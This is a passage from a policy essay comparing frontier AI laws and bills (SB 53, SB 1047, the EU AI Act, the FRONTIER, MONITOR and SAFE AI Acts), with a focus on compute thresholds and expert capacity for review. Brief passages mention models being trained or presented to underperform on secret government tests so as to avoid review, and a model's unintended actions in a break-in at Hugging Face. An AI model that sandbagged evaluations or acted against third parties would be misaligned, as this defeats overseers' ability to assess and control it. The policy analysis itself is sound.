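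That is a good reason for a law that mainly produces information, but verification has so far lagged behind trust. The law requires reports to the state and also protects employees who disclose dangers, but only those whose job involves managing the risk of critical incidents, and legislators removed contractors from the protection. The Carnegie report says that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. According to the report, California also has yet to decide how much detail a framework should contain, more than a year after the law passed. The advocacy group ARI quotes Governor Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough."

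### The agency

The federal government's review of new models leaves the judgment to an agency. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, requires several agencies to develop a classified way to measure AI models' cybersecurity capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The scheme is voluntary, and by its terms the order doesn't authorize mandatory licensing.

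Little else is public. The agencies finished the framework by their August 1 deadline, but the White House wouldn't disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It also withheld the testing metrics and the date when companies would start using them (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The details were still undisclosed in September (CBS News 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the records and got 132 pages, almost entirely redacted (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In mid-October, Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) still couldn't tell which models the framework covered, and called it a "de facto" licensing system. That goes further than the order's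 wording, though a developer may find it hard to refuse a review by a government that also buys its products.

The NSA may well be using an exact score, which would make its threshold a rule. But because any such score is secret, it gives developers no more notice than "reasonable and proper" gave drivers in Montana. The order helps a little by letting developers ask whether a model they are building would be covered, though each answer takes some of the agency's expert time.

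Thirty days isn't long, either. If an assessment takes 60 expert-days, as in the invented example earlier, three specialists would have to work on nothing else for the whole month. If three companies submitted models at once, the agency would need nine. The NSA could probably find them more easily than any other part of the government, because it already employs many cybersecurity specialists. It would have much more trouble finding specialists in biology, which the order's benchmarking doesn't cover.

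The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, without any outside validation. Even an agency with good experts can make mistakes, and under this arrangement nobody outside the agency is in a position to notice them.

### The outside verifier

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centers assess the models and government agencies make the final decision. These centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. This would avoid a common problem with auditors, who may go easy on the clients who pay them. It is less clear that the centers would be independent of the government, since the Defense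 Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have used private auditors. The June 2024 version, analyzed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), would have required developers to get a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor starting in 2028. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have accredited the auditors. The state would have needed fewer experts to judge auditors than to judge every model, but those experts would have needed much the same knowledge.

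If specialists are scarce, auditors will be tempted to check only that a company ran the tests in its protocol, without judging whether those tests were good enough. The certificate may not show whether the auditors made that judgment.

### The court

Under SB 1047, judges and juries would have made the final decision on whether a developer had met the standard. The June 2024 version required a written protocol giving "reasonable assurance" that the developer wouldn't produce a model with an "unreasonable risk" of causing a critical harm. It also required the developer to name tests sufficient to provide that assurance. The final bill instead required "reasonable care", which changed the question from what the evidence shows about the model to how a sensible developer would have behaved. Judges know that question well from ordinary accident cases, where they usually rely on expert witnesses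 and on what others in the trade do. But only a few companies train frontier models, so courts would have had little industry practice to compare against.

The experts in such a case would mostly work for one side or the other. To help the court, the June version had the Frontier Model Division advise the Attorney General on possible violations. It also called for model jury instructions, which could have settled part of what "unreasonable" meant before the first trial. Legislators later dropped the division.

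A developer would have had more reason to take advice under that bill than under SB 53. The Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $1 billion, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's maximum.

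Courts are slow, however. Rudy Stanko waited more than two years for Montana's highest court to rule on a speeding ticket. If the compute needed for a given AI capability halves every eight months, it falls to an eighth in two years, so by the time a court ruled on one model's safeguards, much smaller models might be able to do the same things. The June version of SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask a court to stop a model before anyone was hurt, but only if there was an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Someone would have had to recognize that threat in time and persuade a judge of it. Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court has had to decide such a case under it.

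### Starting broad and adding detail

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with standards, which it calls "principles", while the right detailed requirements are still unknown. A legislature would first require developers to follow high-level principles, such as keeping risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties would closely monitor how developers did so, and the government would urgently hire and train more experts. The requirements would become more specific as people learned which safeguards worked.

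A law might begin by requiring frontier models to be "safe and secure". Later it could require developers to test every model for dangerous capabilities before release, and eventually specify the test protocol. Some requirements can become specific sooner than others. Schuett and colleagues think lawmakers could already specify the kinds of information developers must report, but would leave capability thresholds and the matching safeguards more open because experts disagreed about which safeguards were adequate.

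Their conditions for choosing between the two forms come down to a few questions.

| Question | Favors a principle | Favors a specific rule |
|---|---|---|
| How well do experts understand the risk? | Poorly, or it is changing quickly | Well |
| Do they know what reduces it? | Safety practices are still new | Proven practices exist |
| How much does legal certainty matter? | Companies can cope with some doubt | Companies need a clear answer |
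| Do companies want what the public wants? | Mostly | Often not, unless someone supervises them closely |
| Who has the knowledge? | Mainly the companies | Lawmakers, regulators or technical standards bodies |

Schuett and colleagues don't think the fourth question settles the choice between rules and standards. They assume that AI companies will spend too little on safety if left alone, which seems to favor rules. But the same companies might follow a rule's wording and ignore its purpose, so they recommend close supervision.

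The proposal depends heavily on regulators being better at judging a company's safeguards than at writing detailed requirements for them. This is plausible, because a developer could submit a safety case, a report arguing with evidence that a model is safe enough, and a reviewer could look for weak points without having designed any of the tests. The outside review of Claude Mythos 5.1 worked roughly this way. But a regulator without staff who understood the tests would tend to accept a well-written safety case, whether or not the model was safe.

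Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that regulators have limited expertise, so their plan includes hiring from the start. California has adopted the plan's broad requirements more fully than its provisions for supervision and hiring.

American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from specific requirements toward principles. The shift began in the 1990s, after the rules had failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island and had come to seem too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out that the government began with more nuclear expertise than the industry, because the military had developed the technology first. An AI regulator begins with less expertise than the industry and would have a harder time writing the first set of rules.

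### Are open standards worth the trouble?

A standard can cover a danger that its drafters didn't foresee. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident probably left out the break-in at Hugging Face, but a duty to take reasonable care when testing models could have applied. Someone would still have had to show that OpenAI's test environment was unreasonably weak, but a standard at least lets an investigator look into that question, which a narrow definition may rule out.

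Standards may also make it harder for companies to comply only on paper. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars had software that reduced emissions when it detected an official test. The example is imperfect because the rules prohibited that software too. But companies can also satisfy a standard on paper, for instance by filling a safety framework with ten sections of generalities. Australia's broad nursing-home standards worked fairly well partly because inspectors visited the homes and questioned the staff, which an official who only reads frameworks cannot do.

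A statute can require "reasonable care" for decades without being amended. This saves the legislature time but saves much less expert time, because the regulator still has to keep up with what a careful developer would currently do.

Developers object that they can't predict what an official or a jury will find reasonable. Schuett and colleagues reply that the few companies at the frontier are worth billions of dollars and can handle the uncertainty. That is probably right for OpenAI or Google but not for small developers, so the reply holds only if the law limits the open standard to the largest companies.

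Officials can also use their discretion to treat companies differently. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House previewed its framework with selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organizations from the left and right asked it to publish the framework. Schuett and colleagues see some benefit in unequal treatment, such as supervising a company less closely if it has a good record. But unless other companies know the reason, they can't tell whether lighter supervision is a reward for good conduct or a favor.

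Some of the federal criteria may need to stay secret, because a developer that knew the exact cybersecurity tests could train its model to do badly on them and avoid the review. That doesn't justify hiding the whole framework, since the government could publish who decides, how long a review takes and how a developer can challenge the result without revealing the test questions. The Federation of American Scientists similarly wants the criteria for choosing trusted partners published but the cybersecurity benchmarks kept classified.

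The dependence on companies' knowledge is harder to fix. Schuett and colleagues would give regulators investigative powers and perhaps station some officials permanently in developers' offices. Those officials would learn a great deal, but they might also come to share the company's view of what is reasonable. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had access and knew about serious weaknesses, but they still acted too slowly. A regulator needs people who understand the company, people who are willing to overrule it, and the legal power to do so.

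### What Britain found without legal powers

Britain set out a principles-led approach to AI in 2022 and has no law on the safety of frontier models. It does have experts at what is now the AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 to test models that companies choose to share. In November 2026, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reviewed the results in *Guardrails for growth*. The committee praised the institute's work but found that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action if the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

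The committee identified ten gaps. Britain hasn't defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, so a tester who finds that a model is slightly helpful to a would-be attacker has no agreed threshold to compare that result with. The government also has no statutory right to examine a model and no power to restrict or halt its release. The committee also found gaps in independent verification of companies' safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

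This is fairly strong evidence that principles and skilled testers weren't enough in Britain. It is weaker evidence against open standards, because companies were free to ignore the British principles. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee suggests that Britain may need both targeted laws for known risks and a statutory duty requiring AI developers to prevent harm. That duty would be about as open as the duty of care in SB 1047, but the committee would define more precisely the harms it is meant to prevent. The committee also thinks that regulation will have to become more flexible as the technology changes.

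Those definitions would take expert work, and so would using the new powers. The committee says the government can't manage AI safety unless it can assemble people with the right skills. The institute already has testers, which gives Britain a head start over a state that would have to find them after passing the law. But most companies building the most advanced models are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. A duty to prevent harm would be hard to enforce against a foreign developer that had already published its model's weights.

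## Can a law combine a simple line with expert judgment and keep the line current?

A law can use a number to sort most models and send only the doubtful ones to experts. It can also assign someone to update the number. The European Union's AI Act does both, and American legislators have tried or proposed several other combinations. The designs differ mainly in who must supply the expert judgment and who has the power to act on it.

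### Exceptions above and below the line

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Heavier duties then apply unless the developer rebuts the presumption. To do that, the Center for Data Innovation explains, the developer has to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

The invented model from earlier reached 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP in total. Under the Act, its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the line, and can send its arguments for an exception with the notification. The developer may not have a finished model to test by then, so it may have to base its arguments on forecasts from scaling laws and from its smaller models.

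Suppose the developer expects its model to solve 35 percent of a set of hard programming problems, while the leading models solve 90 percent. Someone at the Commission has to decide whether that comparison is fair. A model that is weak at programming might still be good at virology, and a developer can make any model look weak by giving it too little time or too few tools. AI companies usually want their models to look impressive, but here the developer benefits if its model looks weak. One easy check would be to compare the developer's arguments with what it tells customers. The heavier duties continue to apply unless the Commission accepts those arguments.

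This arrangement can save the Commission a lot of work, because the developer has to produce the evidence and many developers won't try. Suppose 30 models cross the line in a year, five developers contest the presumption, and each review takes 20 expert-days. The Commission uses 100 expert-days to decide which models are in scope, instead of the 1,800 it would need to assess all 30 at 60 expert-days each. But as the line ages, more of the models above it are ordinary and more developers have a good case. With 100 models above the line and half of their developers objecting, the reviews would take 1,000 expert-days a year.

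The Commission could keep its workload down by rejecting nearly every rebuttal, as the FAA did with requests from pilots to fly after 60. The presumption would then work like an ordinary rule but require more paperwork. But if the Commission accepted many rebuttals, it would at least learn that the line had become over-inclusive.

Under the Act, the Commission can also designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, training data, test results and number of users, among other things. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the think tank CSIS, contrasts this with American bills, which often rely on a high compute threshold.

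The Commission could designate the distilled model described earlier, even though training it took only 7 percent of the threshold compute. But its developer has no duty to notify anyone that it has trained a very capable small model. A scientist on the panel or an official would have to notice the model, perhaps from published test scores, and the Commission would then have to gather the evidence. The developer could ask for a reassessment six months after the designation.

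So the two kinds of exception need very different amounts of public expertise. A developer above the line has a reason to pay for tests showing that the law shouldn't cover its model. The Commission must itself find the models below the line that should be covered, because their developers have no reason to volunteer them. An agency with few experts will probably exempt models much more often than it adds them, even though missing a dangerous model could do far more harm.

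### Who can change the number?

Exceptions deal with one model at a time. Once a line fits badly in general, it makes more sense to move it.

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, a measure that takes effect without a new law unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. They normally have three months to object and can extend that by another three. The AI Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators to supplement the compute figure.

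The Commission has not been quick to use this power. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Observers expected tens of models to pass the line in the following months, and the rules were due to become enforceable in August. At the end of April, the Center for Data Innovation still gave the line as 10^25.

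There are good reasons to hesitate before moving the line. A company planning a training run wants to know which rules will apply when the run finishes, and Bertuzzi describes the issue as a test of how adaptability fits with legal predictability. It also isn't clear which way the line should move, even though the study for the Commission's research service recommended raising it. A delegated act can change the number in months, but officials still need evidence that a different number would be better.

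California gives its experts less power. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed that power in a set of changes meant to satisfy the bill's opponents. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and send its recommendations to the legislature.

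The department already approves and oversees the state's own information technology projects. People who are good at that may know little about how much compute a dangerous model needs, so the department will have to hire or borrow specialists. Even if it gives excellent advice in January, legislators still have to pass a bill, which would normally take effect a year later.

Under the committee's amendments to the vetoed SB 1047, the Frontier Model Division would have had both the expertise and the power to update the line. A 2025 federal bill would have separated the two again. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the Secretary of Energy could have proposed a new definition to replace the 10^26 line, but Congress would have had to approve it by joint resolution.

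| Law or bill | Who studies the line | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object |
| SB 1047 as amended in June 2024 (vetoed) | Frontier Model Division | The same division, from 2027 |
| SB 53, earlier version | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| SB 53 as enacted | Department of Technology, every year | The legislature |
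| 2025 federal bill | Secretary of Energy | Congress |

Requiring a vote has some merit, because the line decides which companies must comply with the law, and an agency that can move it can expand its own authority or give in to lobbying with little public scrutiny. But a legislature has even fewer specialists than the agency advising it, and if it does nothing, the old number stays. The legislature could instead let the agency's proposal take effect unless legislators vote it down within, say, 90 days. That is close to the European arrangement, which has the drawback that the line doesn't change unless the agency proposes a new one.

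### Lines that move by themselves

A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, updates without anyone having to propose a change. If the largest run grew from 10^27 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

But a developer couldn't know where the line would be by the time its own model was ready, because that would depend on a rival's plans. The government could solve this by setting the line once a year, based on the largest training run of the previous year. Updating the line would take an engineer a few days if the leading companies had to report their figures. Without such reports, the agency would have to use outside estimates, which can be badly wrong.

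More seriously, a relative line corrects for one kind of proxy drift but worsens the other. If the compute used in the largest run doubles every six months, the line rises fourfold in a year. If the compute needed for an ability halves every eight months, that requirement falls to about 35 percent of its starting level over the same year. A developer could then match a model that was exactly on last year's line using compute equal to about 9 percent of this year's line. With a fixed line, the figure would be about 35 percent.

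A relative line therefore suits a law meant to monitor the newest and least understood models better than one meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons.

The Center for Data Innovation wants to replace the compute line with a definition of frontier models based on the capabilities that create the relevant risks. It proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center, to write the definition in consultation with the private sector and update it regularly. The proposal would also give the country a single definition. Otherwise, the state and European definitions might diverge further.

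This design would need more expertise than any discussed so far, and would need it permanently, because CAISI would have to keep designing and replacing tests for each danger. Companies could provide much of that expertise, but they would then be advising on whether the law applied to them.

A scope based on capabilities is awkward for small developers too, because they would have to test a model before knowing whether they had any duty to test it. CAISI could deal with this by publishing a list of models that are obviously out of scope, such as small ones that only translate text, or by keeping a low compute line as a first filter.

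### Measuring the company

The policy writer Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) for regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI, and for identifying them by a different kind of line, such as annual spending on AI research and development. Much of the danger depends on how a company behaves as a whole, including how it protects its systems and uses its models internally, so it makes sense to attach duties to the company rather than to each model that crosses a line.

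The break-in at Hugging Face is a good argument for this design. If SB 53 had required the largest AI companies to report incidents involving any of their models, it wouldn't have mattered how much compute OpenAI used to train its two models, though the state would still have needed a good definition of an incident.

An accountant can check most of a company's spending but needs some technical help to decide what counts as AI research. A company like Google uses the same data centers for search, advertising and training models, so it could have considerable freedom in dividing the cost among them. Annual accounts also arrive late, possibly after a fast-growing company has trained and released its model.

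The California Report expressed doubt about developer-level thresholds. A company's size is often a poor guide to what it builds. A headcount threshold could cover a bank with 200,000 employees that trains nothing dangerous and miss a startup with 50 that trains a frontier model. Spending on AI research is a better measure than headcount or revenue because it would cover the startup and leave out the bank, but it would still miss a small company that distilled a dangerous model cheaply.

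The federal FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four cosponsors on July 23, 2026, combined company and model lines. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online essay that welcomed the bill, notes that it came only seven weeks after a discussion draft of the much broader Great American AI Act. The July version sorted developers into tiers. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office, the "large" tier required more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI research spending, while the "very large" tier required more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in research spending. Companies in a higher tier also had all the duties of the lower ones. A statement in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Obernolte's office, defends the tiers as a way to spare smaller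 innovators needless red tape.

The tiers match the duties to what a company can afford, so a mistake near one of the lower lines does less damage. But *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Representative Trahan) still defined a frontier model by the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations, and it defined catastrophic risk as harm involving a frontier model. A very large company could therefore have many duties under the bill while some of its best models remained outside the definition. To get the full benefit of a company-level line, a drafter also has to remove the compute line from the duties, or at least lower it.

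### A lower compute line for large companies

In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed lowering the threshold. The proposal would cover developers that develop models taking more than 10^25 FLOP to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

A startup that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP but had $40 million in revenue and spent $200 million on research would be exempt. If it raised enough from investors to spend $1.2 billion on research, it would be covered even with no customers. A supermarket chain with a billion dollars in AI-related savings would be exempt unless it trained a large model itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* listed only four companies that the test would clearly cover (Anthropic,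 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI), with Meta as a possible fifth.

David Sacks objected to the lower line. In October, after a draft bill from Anthropic leaked, he wrote on X that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He repeated the objection in late November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes, Sacks argued that rich laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small firms and independent developers, so a safety law might protect the leading companies from competition.

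One reply is that the size test exempts those small firms. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, describing the leaked draft as a translation of the company's framework into legislative language. If the draft kept the framework's size test, an independent developer would have nothing to comply with, however much compute its model took.

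Sacks did write "eventually", though, and fixed dollar amounts also go out of date. A company with $100 million in AI revenue that triples every year passes $500 million in about a year and a half, but it can afford a compliance department, so the rule would not burden it much. The case is less clear for established software companies. Many now sell products with AI features, and "AI-derived revenue" could mean what customers pay for those features or for the whole product. Under the wider meaning, a large accounting-software company that trained its own model for perhaps $10 million might count as a frontier developer. A legislator could meet most of Sacks's objection and still keep the lower compute line by defining "AI-derived revenue" carefully and adjusting the dollar figures each year.

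Both sides have money at stake. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm, and startups benefit from exemptions. Anthropic would have to obey the law it proposes, and a 10^25 line would cover the many Claude models that a 10^26 line misses. But its largest competitors would bear the same costs, and Anthropic could gain from having one mild federal law instead of several stricter state ones.

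Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thinks Anthropic's business interests shaped its draft bill. Under the draft, outside evaluators could certify themselves. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department's judgment or the evaluators'. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, such as SB 53. After the draft leaked, Cimino said Anthropic would revise the wording on state laws.

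These are serious objections to the draft, but not to its compute line. A low line with weak duties covers the right companies but requires too little of them. The more relevant criticism is that the draft was rigid. Hashim points out that it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what makes a model safe, so only Congress could strengthen the law. Anthropic's own framework notes that dangerous models may need less compute over time, and that a capability threshold may then make sense. Someone would need the authority to make that switch and the expertise to know when to make it.

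### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three substantial frontier AI bills to consider. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff had announced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released draft text of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

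| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a model | Government approval of each model | Government safety standards, and the government can block a model |

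All three bills give officials the power to stop a model, so their success would depend much less on a compute line than SB 53's does. Someone has to decide whether a particular model is too dangerous to release, and a line at 10^25 or 10^26 wouldn't help with that decision. A line would still matter for deciding which developers have to submit to the process.

MONITOR would probably create the steadiest demand for expert time, because every covered model needs approval. If five companies each released eight models a year and each assessment took 60 expert-days, the work would occupy about 11 full-time specialists. Most of them could work for the verification organizations, but the regulator would need enough of its own to notice a careless assessment. FRONTIER relies on similar organizations but with less federal direction about what counts as safe. These specialists are already in short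 supply, and the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

SAFE AI would have the government employ the experts and place them inside the companies, where they could test models before internal use. Working there would also help them oversee models that improve between formal tests. As in bank supervision, however, officials might hesitate to act against a company they know well.

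The SAFE AI draft goes furthest in letting an agency update what companies must do. CAISI could require a developer to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The law would not need to contain a number, because CAISI and the companies would work one out and could revise it. When the sponsors published their outline in November, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said it was "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

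SAFE AI would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which fairly describes what happened to Hugging Face. The victim and its lawyers would then find and pay many of the experts, but only after the damage was done.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of FRONTIER would have. Developers might therefore need more legal advice to comply with a federal definition and several state ones. The overlap would help when thresholds go out of date, because a state could lower its own without waiting for Congress.

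Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem. A new regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, and 18 months is not long for a government agency to do either. But if the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP when the bill passed would take about 2 × 10^25 by the time the evaluators started work. Until then, the Secretary could halt models but would lack the staff to judge which ones to halt.
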